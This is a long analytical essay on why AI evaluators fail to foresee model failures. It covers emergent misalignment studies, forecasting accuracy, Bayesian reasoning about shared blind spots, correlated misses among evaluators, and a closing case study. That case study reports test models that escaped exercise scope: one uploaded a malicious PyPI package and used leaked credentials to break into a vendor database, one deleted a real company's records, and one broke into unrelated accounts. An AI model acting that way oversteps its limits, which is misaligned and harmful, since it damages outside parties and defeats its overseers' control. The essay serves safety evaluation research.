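Later research has made emergent misalignment seem less mysterious. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close various questions were to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. The average somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues grouped answers to up to 20 questions together and reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation, but they found the pattern in many layers.

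They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. They argue that this is ordinary generalisation from data and that nothing like an "evil persona" takes over the model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the improvement. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research describing models in human terms, reports misalignment after training on data with no malicious content. Among coherent responses, 5.9% were misaligned in models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% in models trained on scatological preferences. These rates are similar to some that other researchers found with deliberately harmful data.

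This last result weakens the claim that the original finding was obvious. Anyone who expected malicious training data to produce a malicious model would, by the same reasoning, have expected no harm from training on odd tastes in music. Li and colleagues' finding is a better candidate for an explanation, since anyone with access to a model can calculate the distances before training it. But in 2026, Li and colleagues already knew to look for harmful answers to questions unrelated to the training data. The respondents to the 2025 survey had no such measure and no established reason to look for one, so the later explanation doesn't make their surprise a mistake.

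### Being wrong about pace

Experts can also be surprised by something they have thought about for years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI milestones, and in each case AI systems did better than most participants had expected.

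| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The observed score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

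On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast has a log score of 3.77 and the experts' has 2.45. These are group figures, so they don't show whether the surprise was unanimous. A reviewer would also need to know whether any individual gave the gold medal a 40% chance.

The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of thirty or more. Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, although they were less wrong about AI.

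The tournament organisers asked about an AI winning a gold medal, so participants didn't have to imagine that it could happen, but they were wrong about how soon it would. With emergent misalignment, experts failed to imagine the behaviour itself, and a perfect forecast of GPT-4o's test scores would not have revealed it. A developer that gets the pace of progress wrong should extrapolate its trends and bring forward the tests it had planned for later models. More accurate timelines won't help it anticipate behaviours it failed to imagine, and for that it needs people who will think of different ones.

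Each of the two errors can make the other more likely. An evaluator who thinks models won't be able to escape a test environment until 2028 has little reason to imagine what they would do outside it in 2026. Anthropic's checks for cheating in its training tasks failed partly for this reason, since it had run them with models too weak to find the tricks.

The tournament also showed why a good average score can mislead. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasts of AI failures have the same problem. Suppose one of a hundred possible failures occurs. An evaluator who gave every failure 0% gets an average yes-or-no Brier score of 0.0100, and one who gave every failure 1% gets 0.0099, where lower is better. Their average log scores are infinity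 and 0.056. A developer that ranks its evaluators by Brier score could therefore rely on one who gives every failure 0%.

### Predicting misalignment from training data

Forecasts of AI behaviour can also be automated. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures like emergent misalignment before anyone trains the model. A forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It returns the probability that the training will increase that failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless training normally does.

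Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. For the final test they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so forecasters had to predict how stronger models would behave on new data. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases.

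Leading AI models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a probability. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and the 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour scored 0.448. The models had very probably read about emergent misalignment during training, so knowing that the effect exists evidently did not let them tell which datasets would cause it.

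Chen and colleagues did better, with an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, by dividing the problem among three models. An AI auditor samples the dataset and reports what is wrong with it. Another model scores how strongly the data push towards each type of failure. To assess a particular failure, a simple statistical model then combines that failure's score, the highest score for any failure, how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments, and how often the target model already shows it.

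The researchers compare that Brier score with the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Always answering 22%, the true overall rate, is a tougher baseline that would have scored about 0.17, so the system's advantage is real but moderate. Calibrating the probabilities was harder than ranking the cases. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol combine the same four signals, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than answering 22% every time.

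The results cover only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, which is far less than a frontier model's full training. Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. When the team used the forecasts to filter real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The limitation that matters most to a reviewer is that somebody must name a type of failure before the system can give it a probability. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, including kinds nobody has named, but leave this to future work.

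### Whether a predictable failure can be unforeseeable

A developer might fine-tune a model, find that it has become deceptive and call the result unforeseeable. If a published method would have given that outcome a high probability, the developer can still fairly say that it did not foresee the failure, but its claim that it could not have foreseen it is weak. How weak depends on when the method became available, whether the developer had the data to use it, and what else the method would have flagged.

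On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of case, the system of Chen and colleagues was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both kinds and 22 of every 100 datasets cause the failure, it would flag about 15 of those 22 and about 24 of the harmless 78, so roughly six in ten warnings would be false. A developer that trained on flagged data without investigating would have been careless, but one that investigated, found nothing and went ahead might have acted reasonably and still been surprised.

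Reviewers should not apply the method retroactively either. Chen and colleagues built it from thousands of results that did not exist in February 2025. If a failure is predictable in 2026, that is a good reason to expect more of developers from now on, but it does not justify blaming people who lacked the method.

### Outsiders and working evaluators

One objection to using surveys as evidence about evaluators is that respondents answer quickly, know less than people who test models professionally, and lose nothing by being wrong. Even if emergent misalignment astonished respondents, it might not have surprised evaluators with access to the model.

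The objection is right that a survey of outsiders measures only what people expected from a description, and a working evaluator may have seen odd results in earlier models that the description leaves out. But the researchers who trained the insecure models had the most information about them, and they found the effect by accident. Evans gives a second example, from Anthropic, which trains "helpful-only" models to answer harmful requests so that it can measure how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. According to Evans, some of these models turned out to be partly misaligned, which Anthropic had neither intended nor realised. Anthropic's staff had far better access to the models than any survey respondent, and good reason to care whether they were misaligned.

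Higher stakes don't guarantee better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that the tournament rewarded accuracy, but participants still badly underestimated AI progress. Inside a company, higher stakes can also lead evaluators to record lower probabilities, since an evaluator who writes "30%" beside a serious failure may have to defend it to a manager trying to meet a release date.

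The remedy is to ask the working evaluators as well. Before each major test, they can record forecasts without revealing their names to the managers responsible for the release, while outsiders answer the same questions from a written description. If the insiders put the chance of a result at 20% and the outsiders put it at 1%, the insiders probably know something the description left out, and the developer should find out what it is before the test begins.

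## Judging how much a unanimous miss proves

Suppose every evaluator on a panel recorded a 1% chance of a failure, and then it happened. The panel may still have been right, since about one in a hundred such failures will occur. How strongly a reviewer should suspect a shared blind spot depends much more on how she learned of the failure, and on whether the evaluators could all have missed it for the same reason, than on how many people it surprised.

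### Updating on one failure

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In its simplest version, the reviewer multiplies the odds that the panel has a blind spot by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is a blind spot divided by its probability if there isn't.

Suppose that before a hacking test she puts the chance that the panel shares a blind spot about break-ins at 20%. If it does, the true chance that agents will break into an outside company is 20%. If it doesn't, the true chance is the panel's estimate of 1%. Her starting odds of a blind spot are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 1%, or 20. If a break-in happens, the odds become 20 to 4, a probability of about 83%.

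She learns much less from a year without a break-in. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80 / 0.99, so her probability of a blind spot falls only from 20% to 17%. Four such years would lower it to about 10% if the models stayed the same, but they change during that time.

The panel's confidence has a large effect on the result. If the panel had given the break-in a 10% chance instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio would have been 2 and the reviewer would have ended at 33%. If it had said 0.1%, she would have ended at 98%. Evaluators who round small risks down towards zero therefore lose a good deal of credibility if one of those risks occurs.

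### The selection effect

In that example, the reviewer chose break-ins before the test. Usually, she looks up the estimate after an incident has happened, which changes the calculation.

Suppose the panel had listed 50 independent failures and given each a 1% chance. Suppose also that a blind spot would have raised the chance of one of them to 20%, though she doesn't know which one. Without a blind spot, the chance that at least one of the 50 happens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. With a blind spot, it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.8, or 51.1%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so learning that at least one failure happened raises her probability of a blind spot from 20% to about 24%.

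| Chance of a blind spot beforehand | After a failure she had singled out | After at least one of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 20% | 83% | 24% |
| 50% | 95% | 56% |

This is a selection effect. She is reviewing the incident because it happened, and with 50 candidates, at least one was fairly likely to happen. If exactly one happens, her answer is about 23% even if she knows which one, because she had no more reason to suspect that item than the other 49. She can justify the higher figure only if she has a reason for suspecting that item that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a note, written before the test, that the estimate for break-ins looked too low.

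In *Hand writing*, the statistician David Hand (2015) observes that highly improbable events happen every day. He adds that poor assumptions, often about independence or extreme cases, can make a likely event look very improbable. The reviewer has to decide whether the failure was improbable or only looked that way because of poor assumptions, and she often can't tell from a single incident.

Several incidents together can be strong evidence of a blind spot. Suppose a blind spot would raise the probability of ten of the 50 failures to 20%, rather than only one of them. Three or more failures would then happen in a year with a probability of about 44%, compared with 1.4% if there were no blind spot. Seeing three or more would therefore raise the reviewer's probability of a blind spot from 20% to about 89%. Before she draws conclusions from the incident she was hired to review, she should count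 how many failures on the panel's list have happened and how many haven't.

The OpenAI incident falls somewhere between the two examples. *AI 2027* described the general class of failure in advance, but it is a long scenario with many predictions, and a reviewer who counts only the one that resembles the incident reintroduces the selection effect.

### Why ten evaluators may be little better than one

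If ten evaluators each have a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, and their misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

Suppose instead that six in ten flaws are visible, and each evaluator has an even chance of finding each of them. The other four in ten are invisible to everyone on the panel. Each evaluator still finds 30% of flaws on average, so their individual records look the same as before. But the share of flaws that all ten miss is now 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5¹⁰, or just over 40%. A flaw that all ten miss has a 99.9% chance of being invisible. These are **correlated misses**, which fall on the same flaws more often than they would if the evaluators erred independently.

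Most of that certainty comes from the first few evaluators. If one evaluator misses a flaw, there is a 57% chance that it is invisible, and after five misses the chance is 96%. If the experts all work in the same way, fifty of them missing a flaw is therefore hardly better evidence than five missing it. Adding ten more such evaluators to a panel of ten would cut the share of flaws that everyone misses from 40.06% to 40.00%, while adding one person with a different method, who finds 30% of the invisible flaws, would cut it to 28%.

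Selection affects this argument too. If a developer fixes every flaw that any evaluator finds, then every flaw that later causes an incident is one that all of them missed. This would be true even of ten perfectly independent evaluators, so one unanimous miss can't show whether the panel is independent or correlated. A reviewer can tell the two apart by the share of flaws that everyone misses, which would be about 3 in 100 for the independent panel and about 40 in 100 for the correlated one. A reviewer who finds that one flaw got past everybody should therefore ask how many others did, and how many the panel caught.

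### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) found that programs written by separate teams would fail independently only if every input were equally difficult.

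They illustrate the reason with two coins. Each has a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another, and the two sets of conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The true figure is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², or 26%. It is higher because the same conditions affect both coins, even though neither coin influences the other.

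In the model, each input has an "intensity", the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of the squared intensity. If the programs failed independently, it would be the square of the average intensity. The difference is the variance of the intensity, which is zero only when all inputs are equally hard. A low failure rate doesn't indicate that programs fail independently, because the variance can be large compared with a small average.

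The same reasoning works for evaluators. Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator misses a particular flaw. In the example above, *q* is 0.5 for visible flaws and 1 for invisible ones, with an average of 0.7. Two evaluators both miss a flaw 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1, or 55%, of the time. Independence would predict 0.7², or 49%, and the difference of 6 percentage points is the variance of *q*. For *N* evaluators, the general rule is

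average of *q*ᴺ ≥ (average of *q*)ᴺ,

with equality, for two or more evaluators, only when *q* is the same for every flaw. As *N* grows, the visible flaws contribute less and less to the left-hand side, but a flaw with *q* = 1 contributes as much as ever.

Eckhardt and Lee focused mainly on majority voting, but a panel of evaluators is more like the "1-out-of-*N*" system that Salako and Strigini (2013) describe, which works as long as at least one of its parts does. Correlated failures can make either kind of system much less reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on about one input in 5,000, and the designers want the voting system to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model the system needs seventeen. They had no data, so they made up the distribution of difficulty,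 although researchers have since measured correlated errors in experiments.

Keeping evaluators apart is therefore not enough to make their misses independent. The programmers in the model never speak to one another, but their programs still fail together because the programmers find the same things hard. Real teams also may not be fully separate. In an example from *Modelling software design diversity*, one team finds a mistake in the shared specification, and the managers then send a correction to every team. Evaluators who receive the same briefing about an AI model are in a similar position.

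The result applies to evaluators picked at random from one pool. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and so never fail together. A developer that deliberately chooses evaluators with different weaknesses could therefore have fewer shared misses than if the evaluators failed independently.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

For numerical estimates, a simple formula converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose that *n* judges estimate the same quantity, their errors have equal variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single judge. An average of *m* independent judges would have 1/*m* times the variance, so setting the two equal gives

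*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this equivalent number above 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
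| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, focusing on normally distributed errors. They found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly, so even an unlimited number of dependent experts may leave a decision-maker well short of certainty.

To use the formula, a reviewer needs the correlation between the judges' errors, which differs from how often they agree because two good forecasters will often both be right. She can estimate it only from past questions with known answers, and she can't safely borrow a figure from another field. Broomell and Budescu (2025), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, note that agreement between experts varies considerably from one area of expertise to another.

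The formula also works badly for misses. In the example with invisible flaws, the correlation between two evaluators' misses is 0.06/0.21, or about 0.29, so a hundred evaluators would be worth about 3.4 independent ones. A panel of 3.4 independent evaluators would miss about 30% of flaws, but the panel of a hundred still misses 40%. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how failure varies between inputs, and this example supports them. The effective number of judges is useful for deciding how much weight to give an average forecast, but it can hide a class of flaws that no one on the panel will ever find.

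### When more agreement should lower confidence

In the examples so far, additional agreement adds little evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows that more agreement can also make a conclusion less likely to be true.

They consider witnesses who pick a suspect out of an identity parade. Using figures from an experiment, they assume a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the police have run the parade badly, for instance by choosing volunteers who look nothing like the description. In a badly run parade, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Before any witness looks, the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty.

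With these numbers, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, when three witnesses all pick the suspect. With ten unanimous witnesses it falls to about 59%, and with thirteen to about 52%, barely higher than before the parade. Human memory is unreliable enough that thirteen honest witnesses at a fair parade would almost never all agree. A biased parade is also rare, but it would make their agreement far more likely, and identifications at a biased parade are no evidence of guilt.

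Gunn and colleagues find a similar idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom the judges condemned unanimously. The Talmud's stated reason is that the court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour. Gunn and colleagues' calculation supports the rule statistically, although they admit that the exact figures are unlikely to be right because real judges talk to each other.

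Whether unanimous agreement should worry a reviewer depends on how often competent evaluators normally disagree. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a competent evaluator passes a dangerous model 30% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that makes every evaluator pass the model whether or not it is safe, perhaps because the model recognises every test. If the question is so hard that competent evaluators pass even a safe model only 70% of the time, five unanimous passes make it 93% likely that the model is safe, but ten make it only 79% likely. If they pass a safe model 99% of the time, the likelihood hardly falls as passes accumulate, from 99% after ten to 97% after a hundred.

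Agreement is suspicious, then, when experts would normally disagree. The specialists who rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them plan a chemical attack gave very different answers. If ten such specialists had all given the same score, reviewers would have had reason to check whether they had used the same prompts or seen each other's notes. Similarly, twenty evaluators who independently estimate the chance of a rare failure will probably not all write "1%". If they do, they may have copied it from the same risk assessment.

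Even where agreement never becomes suspicious, a fault in the testing equipment limits how much agreement can prove. Gunn and colleagues take an example from cryptography, where a program may repeat a test to check that a number is prime. Each repetition cuts the chance of wrongly accepting a number by at least a factor of four, so in theory enough repetitions can make an error as unlikely as desired. But a stray memory error can make the program accept every number, and repetition doesn't remove that risk, which was more than 2⁸⁰ times as large as the error rate designers were aiming for. Similarly, running an AI test a thousand times doesn't protect against a mistake in the test environment that affects every run.

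### Improbable events and surprising ones

Almost any incident is extremely improbable when described in exact detail. Nobody could have given a meaningful probability to 1,200 agents sharing a message board at OpenAI, or to 1,100. Reviewers need a way to set aside improbability that comes only from the amount of detail.

The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed one in 1948. His example, which Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, retell, is a hand of thirteen cards at bridge. There are more than 635 billion possible hands, all equally likely, so every deal produces an event with a minute probability and nobody is surprised. For Weaver, an event is surprising when it is improbable compared with the alternatives. His surprise index for outcome *i* is

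*S*ᵢ = (sum of all the squared probabilities) / *p*ᵢ.

The numerator is the expected probability of the outcome. If all outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1, however many there are. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, contrasts this with the number of legs on a randomly chosen person, where two has an index of about 1 and any other number has a very large one.

In the invented forecasts for the emergent misalignment experiment, Ana assigned a 1% probability to the actual result, harmful answers on unrelated topics. Her squared probabilities add up to 0.42, and dividing that by 0.01 gives an index of about 42. Ben assigned the result 10%, and his index is 2.4. A forecaster who knew nothing and assigned 20% to each of the five outcomes would have an index of 1, because she had no expectation for the result to violate, even though she didn't expect it either.

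The index still depends on how finely the reviewer divides the outcomes. Suppose that, of the 50 failures the panel put at 1% each, only the seventeenth on its list happens. If the reviewer treats every combination of failures as a separate outcome, the index is about 60. If she counts only two outcomes, "nothing happened" and "something happened", it is 1.3. Both values are correct, so she has to choose which outcomes to distinguish before she calculates, as she does when grading foresight.

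The statistician I. J. Good regarded Weaver's numerator as somewhat arbitrary and proposed several variants. A more serious limitation for a reviewer is that the index uses only the forecaster's own probabilities. A high value means that the event went against a strong expectation. To judge whether the expectation was mistaken, the reviewer still needs Bayes' rule and a rough estimate of how probable the event would have been if the panel had a blind spot.

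### Failures that nobody has conceived

When nobody thought of a failure, there is no 1% estimate to put into the formula. Philosophers of science call a similar problem unconceived alternatives. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they could think of no other that fitted the evidence, and later replaced it with a very different one that fitted the same evidence equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the sequence from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. At each stage, the evidence at the time already supported the later theories, but nobody had thought of them. Kyle Stanford concludes that scientists today are probably failing to conceive of serious alternatives too, although he accepts that history offers only fallible evidence for this.

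Applied to AI testing, the argument would be that evaluators have repeatedly encountered failures that were not on their lists, so the current list is probably incomplete too.

Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, objects that Stanford picks cases that suit him and ignores contrary evidence. This is the selection effect again, and it has force in AI testing because an incident leads to a public report, but nobody notices when a list of failures was complete. Magnus (2009) takes a middle position, arguing that unconceived alternatives explain why science falls short when it does, and that they should lower confidence in some theories but not all.

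The reply most useful to a reviewer comes from Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*. He argues that failing to find something is good evidence of its absence only to the extent that one would have found it if it existed. Let *a* be the probability that there is no unlisted failure, before considering that nobody has found one, and let *s* be the probability that the evaluators would have found such a failure if there were one. Bayes' rule then gives

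probability that none exists, given that nobody found one = 1 / (1 + (1 − *s*)(1/*a* − 1)).

With *a* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9, the answer is 71%, so a thorough search can overcome a pessimistic starting point. With *s* = 0.3, the answer is only 26%, little higher than the 20% before the search.

Dellsén suggests judging *s* by four things: how hard the subject is to think about, how willing people are to consider alternatives, the size and skill of the community, and how long it has been looking. Most of these count against the evaluators of a new frontier model. They have had little time to study it, and it may do things that no earlier system could. Mature theories in physics score much better, since they have survived decades of attempts to replace them.

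His point about the size of the community needs qualifying in light of Eckhardt and Lee's model, because more evaluators justify more confidence only if they could find different flaws. Ten independent evaluators who each find 30% of flaws have a combined *s* of 97%. With *a* = 0.2, if they find nothing, there is a 90% chance that there is nothing to find. But if 40% of flaws are invisible to all of them, *s* is only 60% and that chance drops to 38%.

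*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) suggests another way to judge a search that has found nothing. Physicists may have found no alternative to a theory because few exist, or because they haven't been diligent or clever enough. To judge which is more likely, they can check how comparable theories fared when tested. If most succeeded, the failure to find alternatives is better evidence that few exist. A reviewer can likewise check how often the same evaluators' earlier lists turned out to be complete.

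Reviewers who doubt a list needn't doubt everything the evaluators say. Chakravartty (2016) argues that scientific realists can escape Stanford's argument by believing only carefully selected parts of a theory. Similarly, a reviewer can trust a measured score on a virology task while doubting the claim that the developer has thought of every way the model could cause harm.

### When to raise the catch-all, and by how much

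*On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* argues that no hypothesis has a probability within the class of all conceivable theories, because that class is undefined. This is a fair objection to assigning a probability to "some theory we haven't thought of". It is a weaker objection to setting aside a catch-all probability for unlisted outcomes in answer to a question such as "will a serious failure that is not on this list occur within a year of release?" If the list is fixed and "serious" is defined, the answer will be yes or no, and evaluators can score their forecasts.

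Physicists also estimate how likely it is that the true explanation is one nobody has thought of. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) gives this a modest probability, based on experience in similar contexts, and lets optimists and pessimists choose different values. Evaluators can use the same kind of experience to choose a starting estimate.

Suppose a developer has released ten models and none has had a serious unlisted failure. Laplace's rule of succession treats every underlying failure rate as equally likely beforehand. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next trial. The probability that the eleventh model will have a serious unlisted failure is therefore 1/12, or 8%. If it does have one, the probability for the twelfth rises to 2/13, or 15%.

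*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a variant that starts with a 50% chance that exceptions never occur, which here means that the lists are always complete. After ten clean releases, this gives a catch-all of only 1/144, or 0.7%. A single unlisted failure rules out that possibility and raises the catch-all to the same 15%. That is about a twentyfold increase for a developer that had half-believed its lists were complete, but only a doubling for one that had expected an occasional gap. Both rules treat the releases as alike, so 15% is probably too low if each model can do more than the last.

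The reviewer can also use the probability of a blind spot to set the catch-all. Suppose the chance of an unlisted failure in the coming year is 5% if the evaluators have no blind spot and 25% if they have one. If the chance of a blind spot is 20%, the catch-all should start at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%. How much it should rise from there depends on what happens.

| Event | Chance of a blind spot afterwards | New catch-all |
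|---|---|---|
| At least one of 50 failures listed at 1% each | 24% | 10% |
| A failure on no list | 56% | 16% |
| A failure listed at 1% that the reviewer had singled out | 83% | 22% |

A listed failure can raise the catch-all estimate more than an unlisted one, because evaluators without a blind spot would still have given a 5% chance to an unlisted failure but only a 1% chance to the one singled out. This assumes that a blind spot about one failure makes other omissions more likely. If the reviewer thinks the panel was wrong only about break-ins, she should correct its break-in estimate and leave the catch-all alone.

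She should also leave it alone when listed failures happen about as often as the panel predicted. If somebody foresaw the failure but the list left it out, she should add it with that person's probability and ask what else the person knows. Outsiders who see only the published list should use a higher catch-all than the staff who wrote it, because staff may know of gaps that the list doesn't mention, as they did with the draft system card for Mythos 5.1.

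As when grading foresight, a listed item covers a failure if taking it seriously would have led to the necessary precautions. The item "A model gains unauthorised internet access" covers much of what went wrong at OpenAI, but not hundreds of agents working together. The catch-all for multi-agent tests should therefore rise more than the one for single-agent tests.

Any probability added to the catch-all must be taken from other outcomes, because the total must stay at 100%. If evaluators shrink every other entry in proportion, the known failures will look less likely than before the incident, although nobody has learned anything reassuring about them. It is better to take the increase from "nothing goes wrong". If the reviewer later discovers which of the evaluators' assumptions was wrong, she can move part of the catch-all's probability to specific failures that follow from it, and the evaluators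 can start testing for those.

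## Finding the assumption that the evaluators shared

A unanimous miss becomes much more useful once a reviewer can identify the false belief behind it, because she can then look for what else the evaluators got wrong by holding it. She probably won't find the belief written down, since nobody puts "the model will leave strangers alone" in a test plan. If she asks the evaluators for their assumptions, they will tend to give the ones they have already worried about. She therefore has to infer the belief from what they did.

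### Working back from decisions to beliefs

The reviewer goes through each evaluator's decisions separately and asks what would have to be true for each one to be safe. A team that leaves a hacking test running overnight with nobody watching must believe that the model can't reach anything valuable, or that it would do no harm if it could. She lists each belief as a statement that could be false, and notes the setting, prompt or e-mail that shows the team relied on it. She makes separate lists for suppliers and outside testers. She keeps the lists apart until all of them are finished, because an evaluator who reads a colleague's list will probably agree with most of it.

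She then marks the beliefs that appear on every list. Evaluators share thousands of beliefs, nearly all of them true, so she also traces each marked belief to its source, which suggests who else is likely to hold it.

| Source | How several evaluators come to share the belief | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One firm builds test environments for several developers | Contracts and set-up notes |
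| Benchmark | Everyone uses the same tasks and trusts that they work | The creators' paper, and tasks no model has solved |
| Threat model | Everyone plans for the same kind of attacker | Risk assessments |
| Training | Evaluators learned the job from the same people or guides | Methods guides and staff histories |
| Incentive | Everyone has the same reason not to check | Release schedules and targets |
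| Old decision | Someone accepted a risk years ago and nobody has reopened the question | Dated risk approvals |

Last, she asks which belief the evaluators would only have had to doubt for someone to run the missing test. Hindsight bias can affect her answer here too, so she can tell evaluators who don't know the case which belief is in doubt and ask what they would test.

### Anthropic's four incidents

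All four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve secret data from a fictional target's computer. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

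One partner, the security firm Irregular, had built all the exercises. Irregular tests models for several leading developers. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had invented a company name for a scenario about a malicious employee. They normally check that an invented name belongs to no real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Nearly every run stayed inside that network, but in a handful of cases a model targeted the real domain instead.

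The companies' accounts reveal at least three beliefs that turned out to be false.

| Belief | Who relied on it | Source | Test that a doubt would have prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise has no internet access | Anthropic, which told the models so | Supplier | Try to reach an outside address from the test machine |
| The fictional company has no real namesake | Irregular | Old decision | Search for the name again before every run |
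| A model that reaches real systems will recognise them and stop | Anthropic, and probably Irregular | Earlier tests, which had shown only milder misbehaviour | An exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within its scope |

It is unclear whether Irregular also believed the exercise was offline. It describes the internet access as unintentional, but argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. It also plans to document each test's set-up more clearly "to prevent future misunderstandings". Each company may have thought the other had dealt with the connection.

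Anyone who doubted the connection could have tested it in under a minute, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But a connection test provides no information about the model. Getting that information requires the exercise in the table's last row, which Anthropic had never run.

The belief about the internet connection probably helps explain why nobody ran that exercise either. If a test machine is sealed, it matters little whether the model can tell a simulation from the real world, so evaluators have little reason to find out. A reviewer who has to choose one belief should therefore choose the one about the connection. She should still record the belief about the model separately, because closing the connection doesn't correct it, and deployed models interact with many real systems.

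### The same incidents under CAST

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), one of the best-known methods for investigating complicated accidents. She treats an accident as a failure of control rather than as a chain of broken parts. The investigator names the loss and the rule that should have prevented it, then maps who controls whom and what information comes back to them. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed sensible at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses in the whole arrangement and recommends changes.

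In Anthropic's case, the loss was damage to outside companies, and the rule was that a model under test must not act on systems outside the exercise. Anthropic commissioned the tests and decided which safeguards to turn off. Irregular built the environment that was supposed to confine the model. Information about the network and the model's behaviour should have passed from the environment to Irregular, and from Irregular to Anthropic.

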